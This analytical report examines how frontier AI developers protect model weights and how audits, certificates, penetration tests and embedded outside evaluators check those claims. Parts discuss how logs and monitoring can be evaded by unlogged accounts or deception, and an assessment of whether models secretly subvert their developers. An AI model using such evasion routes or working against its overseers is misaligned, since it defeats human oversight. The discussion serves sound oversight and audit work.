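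In the framework, OpenAI promises that third-party auditors will regularly validate the controls and that it will publicly summarise the findings. Outsiders could check these two promises more easily, and both are now due because OpenAI has since rated several models High.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is written in the present tense. The company says that its weights "are protected" through encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. It says it also limits access to software interfaces that reach the model's parameters, caps how fast people can use those interfaces, screens staff and contractors, and watches for unusual activity.

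Here OpenAI claims that the controls exist, which goes further than the earlier document. But it mentions multi-party approval only in a bracketed list of examples, so a reader can't tell which copies of the weights require it, who approves access, or how long access lasts. OpenAI also says it restricts outgoing connections by default where models run. That could make theft harder, but it isn't a cap on the total data leaving the environment.

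The heading above these controls refers to "unreleased model weights". That most naturally means weights OpenAI hasn't published, which would include those of every private model it sells. It could also mean only the weights of models that haven't launched yet, a much smaller group. An auditor would have to settle which meaning applies before listing the systems to inspect.

OpenAI names its outside checks, a SOC 2 Type II audit and an ISO 27001 certificate, but its newer framework contains no findings from either. When OpenAI (2026) published that framework, it said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the newer one adds to it and doesn't replace it.

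OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it had no models at Critical, its top danger rating, and that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

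When OpenAI first reported that Astra might be Critical, it had not finished the update it had expected to make by then. But in the August announcement, it said it was implementing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" and pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. The pause is a good sign, since stopping work is expensive. It also implies that some of that work fell short of the new requirements on 7 August. OpenAI didn't say whether the gaps concerned the weights, the isolation of its test environments or something else on its list.

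### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, instead gives each dangerous ability a recommended security level "in line with the RAND framework". It recommends level 2 for models that help people carry out serious chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI progress. It recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, and adds that the whole field must adopt that level for such models.

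This at least points readers to a published description of the attacker, and it allows a rough comparison. For models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop organised criminals. Google's nearest equivalent calls for level 2, which on RAND's scale stops less capable thieves. The comparison is inexact because the two companies define their thresholds differently. It also covers only the security each company calls for, and Google may do more than that.

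Google has defended large systems for decades, so it could well have strong security for its model weights and publish very little about it. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that most people look to Google as one of the leaders in security, though she said this to introduce a cautionary tale about an engineer there who took more than 500 documents on chip design.

For a model at the "high" risk level, Meta's text limits access to a core research team and adds protections against hacking. At the "critical" level, it limits access to a small number of experts, with protections "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". An inspector could count the people with access at either level, but that qualification is harder to test because only Meta can say what is commercially practicable. Oddly, the qualification appears at the highest risk level and not at the one below, although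 Meta says it will stop developing a critical model if it can't mitigate the risk.

SpaceXAI makes the strongest claim and gives the least support for it. Its policy, published under the name xAI, says that the company "has implemented" security standards sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Read literally, that covers everyone from hobbyists to crime syndicates, as well as the company's own engineers. Anthropic explicitly excluded engineers who can request access to the weights from its own claim. SpaceXAI may not have meant its claim this broadly. The passage then describes measures against distillation, which protect the model's outputs, but it doesn't name any control that stops someone from copying the weights.

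### Microsoft and Amazon

Neither company is among the five, but both host other developers' models, including Claude. Their texts are in some ways better than those above.

Microsoft says its protections for high-risk models should stop most cybercrime groups and insider threats. They include encrypted weights and limits on who can access the most capable models. For models at critical risk, Microsoft says further work is needed and that requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth. Anthropic, by contrast, reported in 2025 that it already had preliminary bandwidth limits. That could reflect a real difference between the companies, or just the difference between limits set in software and limits built into hardware.

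Amazon gives the most concrete description after Anthropic's. Engineers working with model data must belong to a particular permission group, use a company-managed device and log in with a hardware token. Amazon encrypts the data with keys from a service certified to a US government standard. It says it also encrypts temporary local copies made for experiments, which addresses RAND's concern about less secure copies. Encryption protects a forgotten copy from someone who finds the disk, but not from an engineer who is allowed to decrypt it, and Amazon's passage doesn't mention a second approver.

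Mistral and DeepSeek had no policy on METR's list. Both publish the weights of many of their models, so weight security matters less to them. Their absence from the list doesn't show how they protect any weights they keep private.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, recommends encrypting weights and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks. The Forum calls this second measure "quorum-based access", which is the same idea as two-party authorization. It drew its advice from member firms' publications and conversations with their security experts, and says it wants to give a baseline understanding of how firms approach security now. However, the brief goes on to give recommendations, which the Forum says may not apply to every firm in every situation. The brief is decent evidence that security staff at these companies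 agree quorum-based access is a good idea, but it doesn't identify which companies use it.

### AI Lab Watch's case that the plans aim too low

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI companies' safety policies, says the plans provide only about SL3 or SL4 for very powerful models, and argues that this would be far too little.

If a company builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research and a rival immediately steals it, the company can't slow down to make the model safe without the rival overtaking it. Stopping the most capable thieves takes SL5. AI Lab Watch doesn't think SL5 is necessary yet, but expects it to take a couple of years to build, so a company that waits until it needs SL5 will be too late. Because SL5 would slow research down, no company wants to adopt it alone.

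The claim about the plans is right for Google, whose highest recommendation is SL4. The timing is less certain, because AI Lab Watch says it doesn't know the details of the cost or lead time and is passing on impressions from conversations with security people. Its argument also depends on how quickly AI systems start to speed up research, since the lead time matters a great deal if that happens soon.

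This complaint is separate from the one about evidence, because a company could meet SL3 in full, with an audit to prove it, and AI Lab Watch would still say it had aimed too low. The newsletter's comments on individual companies are more useful for judging what they have deployed.

It found OpenAI's requirements for High models too vague to easily tell whether a company met them, and guessed that they amounted to "SL2 or slightly better". It said Google offered recommendations without details. It argued that because Anthropic excludes many insiders from the threats it commits to stopping, it also leaves a gap for outsiders, who can hack an insider's account. Anthropic claims to stop that kind of attack, so the argument holds only if the controls on compromised accounts don't work well.

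A second piece, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists what a better security section would contain. OpenAI would say which threats and attackers it plans to withstand and which it doesn't. It would report security incidents, which AI Lab Watch says OpenAI has declined to share. It might make downloading the weights hard even for staff, and it would aim to be able to reach at least SL5.

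OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework names specific controls on the model weights and limits staff access to the interfaces that reach them. It also describes how OpenAI decides whether an incident is serious enough to report to the authorities, although it doesn't promise to publish a record of incidents. The company still names no class of outside attacker and sets no RAND level as a goal, so readers can tell little more than before about which attackers the controls would stop.

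Google's version 3.0 keeps the word "recommended", and its highest level still depends on the rest of the field.

The AI Lab Watch newsletter asked companies to say what security would be appropriate if they didn't have to worry about competitors, and to admit it when they fall short. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closest to meeting this request. It recommends roughly SL4, which is lower than AI Lab Watch wanted, but it also says Anthropic can't commit to this level alone, which is the kind of admission the newsletter asked for. AI Lab Watch had also predicted that companies would probably abandon their plans when strong security became costly. Anthropic's change from a requirement to an industry-wide recommendation fits that prediction, though the company gives other reasons for rewriting its policy.

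AI Lab Watch also says in a footnote that a company can't simply choose to demonstrate its security level, so each company will reasonably suspect that the others are cutting corners on security. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic policies that it examined all left room to weaken protections if competitors didn't match them.

OpenAI's version of this clause is the strictest. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. This test is hard to apply to weight security, because OpenAI would need to know how well a rival guards its weights, and outsiders mostly can't find that out. Independent audits would help the companies as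 well as the public, since a company that trusts its rivals' security has less reason to weaken its own.

### Ratings that score what companies disclose

Two outside ratings are based on companies' published statements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour, using a detailed rubric for eight promises that companies began making to the US government in 2023. One promise was to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders.

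The average score across all the promises was 53%, but for weight security it was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies disclosed nothing that earned a point there, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

The study scores companies on what they publish, so it doesn't show that eleven of them fail to protect their weights. A company that encrypts every copy of its weights and requires two people to approve access gets zero if it mentions neither control, while one that runs its controls badly could score quite well by describing them fluently. Someone who rescored OpenAI today could credit it with multi-party approval because of its May 2026 publication, even if the company had used that control for years before mentioning it.

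The low scores are still informative because these companies had promised the government that they would invest in this protection, and most gave the public no way to judge whether they had. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed network plan would help a thief. But Anthropic and Amazon have both named controls without publishing anything like that, so the others could probably say more than they do.

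The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. Weight security isn't one of the six areas, so the overall grade combines what a company says about protecting its weights with its risk assessments, governance and other topics. Companies can include unpublished information in their questionnaire answers, but these are still the companies' own statements, and the reviewers don't inspect their systems.

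### What experts guess companies actually do

Few outsiders have offered a view on the companies' actual level of protection. Thiergart gave the most specific one in May 2025, guessing that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

Thiergart's guess carries some weight because she co-leads a group of around 40 people from across the industry that is trying to make SL5 possible within three years, and she has probably heard things that never appear in a policy. That role also gives her a reason to emphasise how far companies have to go. She didn't name the companies at each level or say how she placed them, so "most" may not include three of the five companies that count here.

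The other estimate comes from RAND's 2026 study of how to protect research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the measures at the lower levels match industry best practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". These levels are for protecting training methods, and RAND numbers them separately from its levels for weights, so the estimate supports Thiergart less than it first appears to.

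RAND says that protecting a training method first requires an appropriate level of weight security, with further measures on top. So if most developers really do follow the lower levels for know-how, they probably have at least basic protection for their weights too. But RAND says only that they "might" follow those levels. It designed the study to work out what each level would require, and did not set out to measure which companies had reached which level. The same summary says that most organisations handling sensitive AI techniques "could implement quickly" the measures for levels 1 and 2, which suggests that some hadn't done so yet.

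Even if both estimates are right, they suggest only that most frontier developers could probably stop a professional thief looking for an easy target. RAND's requirement that more than one person authorise sensitive access starts at SL3, the level Thiergart thought most of these developers were still working towards.

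## What certificates and audits examine

OpenAI supports its Frontier Governance Framework with a SOC 2 Type II audit and an ISO 27001 certificate, and Anthropic also has both. To get them, a company must show outside auditors evidence that the public never sees, so such audits and certificates could in principle replace guesses like Thiergart's. Whether they do depends on which systems the auditors examined and how they tested them.

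### How an auditor tests a control

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can open its model weights without a second person's approval. The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, meaning the systems, sites and dates the audit will cover. They also agree on the criteria, which restate the claim in terms the auditor can judge true or false. One criterion might be that whenever someone opens the weights, another person has approved it within the previous eight hours. Without the time limit, an approval from March could count for access in June.

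The auditor then reads the policy, settings and code to judge whether the control's design would work if everybody followed it. The design fails if an engineer can hold two accounts and use one to approve requests from the other, even when the approval records are in order. If the design looks sound, the auditor usually follows one real request from start to finish to check that the company runs the system it described.

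So far the auditor knows only that the control could work. To test its operating effectiveness, the auditor gets the full list of accesses from the period, draws a random sample and asks for the evidence behind each sampled access. For model weights, that list should come from the storage system's own log.

When an access breaks the criteria, the auditor records it as an exception and finds out what happened. An exception is minor if an approval appears a minute late because two clocks were out of sync. It is more serious if an assistant approved requests with a manager's security key, because the manager may never have seen them. Auditors also look for patterns, since three exceptions from one team on one weekend probably have a single cause.

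The audit report sets out the scope, criteria, tests, exceptions and conclusion. Auditors in other industries say whether they are giving "limited" or "reasonable" assurance (Brundage, Dreksler et al., *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Reasonable assurance is stronger, but it isn't a guarantee. Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, though much of the public believes a clean audit rules it out.

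### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all accesses broke the rule. A randomly chosen access is then fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were above the bound, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical company whose staff accessed the model weights 10,000 times in a year.

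| Accesses checked, no exceptions | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in 10,000 accesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | about 11% | about 1,130 |
| 59 | about 5% | about 495 |
| 299 | about 1% | about 100 |

An auditor can find no failures in a sample of 25 accesses even if more than a thousand accesses were unapproved. If the auditor checks 59 accesses, finding one failure instead of none raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 5% to about 8%.

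A failure rate of a few percent is tolerable for most business controls, but it is harder to accept for model weights, because a thief may need to read the file only once. Sampling is good at detecting frequent failures but poor at detecting a single theft. If exactly one of the 10,000 accesses was a theft, a sample of 59 has about a 0.6% chance of including it.

Both the reads and the approvals are digital records, so a program can check all 10,000 reads against the approvals and flag any without a valid one. The auditor can then reserve the sample for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the approver had any reason to believe the justification.

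The bound also depends on how the auditor gets the sample. If the company picks the 25 accesses, the formula doesn't apply, because the company may have picked ones that were properly approved. The bound also fails if the log is incomplete. Suppose the 10,000 logged accesses were all properly approved, but engineers opened the weights another 2,000 times without approval through an unlogged backup account. The true failure rate is 2,000 out of 12,000, or about 17%. A sample of 59 from the log will contain no failures and suggest a rate below 5%. Checking every entry wouldn't reveal the failures either, because none of them are in the log.

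An auditor has to test an access log before relying on it. The auditor can read a harmless file by every known route and check whether each read appears in the log, or compare the log with a separate record, such as the network's count of data leaving the storage system. The auditor should also find out who can pause the logging or delete entries. These checks can expose a gap, but they can't rule out a route that nobody thought of.

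### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

SOC 2 is a type of report from the American accounting profession. A company describes its system and the controls that protect it, and an independent accountant examines them against published criteria. The criteria always include security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

In a Type I report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on one date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period. The consultancy guide *What Certifications Anthropic Holds* gives the typical period as six to twelve months. A company could pass a Type I examination the day after it switched on two-party authorization, before anyone had used it. A Type II report is much better evidence because the accountant has to examine what people did.

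The SOC 2 criteria require a company to restrict access to authorised people but let it choose the controls, so one manager's approval might be enough. A Type II report therefore can't show that two-party authorization worked unless the company listed it as a control and the accountant tested it on the systems that hold the weights. The report can also reach a favourable conclusion even if some tests found exceptions. And it may leave out a supplier, such as a cloud provider, and refer readers to that supplier's own report, which matters for a model like Claude, whose weights are stored on other companies' machines.

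ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company identifies information security risks, chooses controls, checks them and fixes problems. It includes a list of reference controls, and the company writes a Statement of Applicability explaining which ones it uses. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 27001* compliance page. Auditors also sample records for these certificates, but the certificate doesn't list the tests or the exceptions.

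A certificate does have to identify what it covers. For instance, Bureau Veritas (2026) issued a certificate for "IBM Cloud Infrastructure (IaaS)", which runs until October 2029 if the management system keeps working satisfactorily. The certificate covers that one business within IBM, not the whole company.

ISO 42001 takes a similar approach to managing AI. When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January, it described policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring of its systems' behaviour, transparency, and clear oversight. It didn't mention who can access the model weights. A company could follow such policies well and still keep a poorly protected copy of a model in research storage.

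The certifier was Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes a committee that safeguards the firm's impartiality and a public directory where anyone can check whether a client's certificate is still valid. These arrangements matter because companies usually pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recount that Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and that Andersen ended up checking work it had helped to design.

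### The certificates Anthropic and OpenAI hold

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish lists of their certificates.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type II | Yes | Yes, latest period July 2025 to June 2026 |
| ISO 27001 | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 42001 | Yes | Not on its July 2026 product list |
| Others | SOC 2 Type I, CSA STAR Level 2 | ISO 27017 and 27018 for cloud services, ISO 27701 for privacy, CSA STAR |
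| How the company describes the coverage | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | Named products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API |
| Training clusters or weight storage in that description | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's coverage is easier to examine. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) page lists eight enterprise products. Six are in scope for SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents, are each in scope for two of the three. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes the scope of its ISO 27001 certificate more narrowly, as the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu services. Neither page names a training cluster, a research environment or a place where the company stores weights. Yet OpenAI's framework cites these types of audit as outside checks on how the company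 protects "unreleased model weights".

The list of products doesn't mention weights, but such a list wouldn't normally mention storage. Some working copies of the weights are probably on systems that the auditors examined, because the API can't answer a request unless a server has loaded a model. The same is probably true of Anthropic. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a reseller's document about a Texas programme for cloud services, states that all processing for Claude's API takes place in a production environment with a SOC 2 Type II assessment.

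Even when a model is inside the audited environment, the audit may not check how the model is protected. Companies get these audits largely to satisfy customers, who want to know whether their own data is safe. An auditor could thoroughly test whether each customer's files are kept separate without checking which employees can copy the model. Copies used outside the products, in training and research, may not have been audited at all.

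Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one part of a company can give a misleading picture of the whole. For example, a developer can have good login controls, rate limits and abuse monitoring on its public API while leaving its weight storage or internal code comparatively exposed. An audit of the API alone would miss those weaknesses.

Audits can also predate the safeguards a company announces. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 period ended on 30 June 2026, and the company announced on 7 August that it was implementing enhanced weight protections for Astra, so the audit can't have tested protections that weren't yet in place. Anthropic received its first ISO 42001 certificate four months before it announced its ASL-3 controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an entry for that standard created or renewed in October 2025. A later auditor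 may therefore have looked at the new controls, but the entry doesn't describe the audit's scope.

The full SOC 2 reports should answer many of these questions, because they describe the audited system and list the tests. OpenAI gives its report to customers with an account on its portal, and Anthropic lets people request copies. But these reports usually come with conditions, and EFROS's *OpenAI ChatGPT* page, which tracks the company's compliance, says OpenAI's report is available under a nondisclosure agreement. A bank that buys ChatGPT Enterprise might know whether the auditor tested access to the weights but not be allowed to share that information.

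Anthropic's rules suggest that it doesn't think a SOC 2 report is enough for its more dangerous models. Its ASL-2 standard, which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, gave SOC 2 as an example of outside validation. Its ASL-3 standard listed SOC 2 as useful guidance but separately required plans to audit the controls by sampling. That requirement would be hard to explain if a SOC 2 audit already sampled the controls that protect the weights.

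This comparison doesn't cover Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. They may well hold similar certificates, but anyone using those as evidence about weights would need to check their scope and dates too.

### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a company hires skilled attackers to break into its systems under agreed rules. If the test is of how well model weights are protected, the target might be a decoy file stored alongside the real weights. The testers can look for weaknesses outside the company's list of controls. They could take over a contractor's laptop, find a forgotten password in a code repository and use it to reach a backup server that the approval system doesn't cover.

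Actively attacking a system can expose problems that a sample of access records would miss, because each control may work as described while the controls together still let an attacker in. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that active attacks should be a core part of security audits. They also note that such tests can find serious vulnerabilities that even well-qualified internal teams have missed.

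If the testers get in easily, the defences probably wouldn't stop real attackers with similar skills, but if they fail, a better team with more time might still succeed. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop attackers who can spend several months, so a small team's failure to break in after two weeks doesn't show that a company meets it. A top-priority state operation is even harder to simulate. If a company forbids testers to bribe its staff, the test also won't show whether bribery would work.

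Anthropic hires outside specialists to simulate attacks, which it says are meant to confirm that its safeguards work or to find weaknesses it has overlooked. It also pays people who report vulnerabilities. Both measures are sensible, but its ASL-3 report doesn't include results, so readers can't tell whether anyone reached the model weights or how hard they tried.

### Internal audit

Large companies usually also have an internal audit team, which checks how other departments manage risk and reports to the board. The team is independent of the managers whose work it examines, but not of the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices a developer would face in creating one.

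Some proposed audits would examine a model's behaviour, others would examine governance, and "system-level" audits would cover access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of weights. An audit of behaviour alone would not assess the risk of the weights being stolen.

System-level audits also look fairly practical. Gomez and colleagues rate their cost as medium because traditional IT and security auditors already have most of the skills needed. The findings should stay valid longer than those about a model's behaviour, since access controls change more slowly than models and the attacks on them.

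A developer could employ the auditors itself, hire an outside firm, or put an internal head of audit in charge of outside specialists. Employees can inspect sensitive systems without more outsiders learning how those systems work, but people may question the employees' independence. An outside firm would raise fewer doubts about independence, but more outsiders would learn how the systems work. The third option is probably best for auditing the security of model weights, because internal staff could handle the access logs while an outside specialist checked the staff's methods.

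Such a team could do work like Anthropic's planned sampling-based audit, whose findings would be shared with management. The audit would be useful to the company even if no one outside saw the results. But in December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance in the industry extended to company-wide controls or compliance with developers' own safety frameworks. Their paper describes options but isn't evidence that developers have adopted them.

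### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Audits can differ greatly in depth, and a company can call any of them "independent". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer justifies. Some of the paper's nearly fifty authors come from organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, but their organisations could also benefit if companies bought more assessments.

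AALs measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the quality of the safeguards. An audit at a high AAL could conclude that a company's security is terrible, or that it reaches only RAND's SL2. The costs below are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff to interview | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
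| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | A partial view inside models, samples of training and testing logs, governance records, past incidents, staff from several teams | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
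| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The paper calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice because even audits at that level are unusual. Its review of the field found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with special access rarely had it for more than a few weeks, and companies decided what those evaluators could see. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but notes that some other industries wouldn't consider work at this level an audit.

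An AAL-1 audit would provide little evidence that a developer's controls on access to model weights work, because the auditors focus mostly on how the model behaves and largely accept the company's statements about everything else. At AAL-2, which is supposed to reveal basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice, auditors could test two-party authorization by sampling its records. They would still assume that the areas they sampled were typical and that the company wasn't deceiving them, so they could miss a backup account that was left out of the records.

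AAL-3 is the first level at which auditors would directly verify every important part of a company's information security. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, which reveal whether someone has altered an entry. These logs don't record access that bypasses the logging system, which is one reason to combine them with inspections, hardware checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

### Why the higher levels aren't ready

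Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by early to mid-2026, given better ways to protect trade secrets and more standardized methods. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Their most optimistic dates, if large investments began soon, were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, and they described both as uncertain.

One obstacle is that deep access creates a security risk, because an auditor who can examine every model might leak one. In theory, auditors could run tests in a secure environment that prevents them from taking anything away and the company from watching. OpenMined, which builds software for this purpose, has tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in production.

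Auditors at these levels also need to know that they have seen all of a company's models. The paper proposes accounting for the company's computing power, so that a large hidden training run would show up as missing chip time, but calls this technically hard. At AAL-4, auditors would also check the hardware itself, including by taking apart samples to look for tampering.

There also aren't enough people to do these audits. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety assessments of frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. AAL-3 would need several accredited teams working with a developer for years, paid by someone other than that developer. Funding now comes mostly from philanthropy and AI companies.

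### What the review found on information security

Weight security has an advantage over most AI safety work because penetration tests, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates are mature and widely used. Brundage and colleagues found that some leading developers use conventional security auditors and that many may have good conventional security, but that outside assessment of AI-specific problems, including the protection of model weights, was "far less developed".

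The paper compares four categories of risk across company policies, two American state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Information security is the only category that all of them fully include. Outside assessors have nevertheless concentrated on what models can do, particularly in biology, chemistry and hacking, and have paid much less attention to the companies' internal systems.

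According to the paper, outsiders mostly measure models' properties instead of confirming specific claims, partly because developers have made few claims precise enough to confirm. For instance, an auditor could sample several records to check Anthropic's two-party rule, but would have no particular record to sample for SpaceXAI's broad claim about non-state attackers.

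## What outside assessors inside the companies are allowed to check

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outside researchers work inside their companies and study unreleased models and internal records. These "embedded" assessors might be able to check how a company protects its model weights, depending on what the company has agreed to show them.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These are the five major developers plus Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to a law firm's summary,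 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
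3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

In the third layer, an outsider tests the controls in the first layer, which sounds much like a test of operating effectiveness. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes those controls in terms of what models can do and how they behave, and doesn't mention theft of the weights. A company could interpret "cybersecurity" to include its own defences, but it could also keep its promise without giving an outsider access to the systems that store the weights.

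The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs. An auditor usually tests a company's controls by examining its records, while an evaluator usually tests the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are supposed to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic's AI management system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers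 could still take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and conflicts, and independent checks on their work.

Schellman sells this kind of assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring it business and might favour accredited audit firms over small research groups. Her objection holds regardless of that commercial interest, because it concerns what the accord leaves undefined. She also concedes that assurance professionals aren't automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

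### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators on 12 September. On 15 October, the company announced that it had let in the first team and was setting up three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

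Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. Evaluators in the third tier, which only METR has reached, have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

Anthropic is also working on a partnership with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. It would cover areas including model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Anthropic says all its partnerships except the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

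Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

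Anthropic restricts access to architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share them when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

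METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, and admits that the comparison isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, but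 he still prefers the arrangement to having none.

Krell's point applies especially to weight security. A team that can't read everything will probably start with the subjects it knows best, and METR specializes in the behaviour and abilities of AI models.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study how AI models behave or work internally.

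Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026): that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Six people will work on this for four months and publish two reports.

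METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can examine samples of the model's intermediate versions and the monitoring records, and set its own priorities within agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

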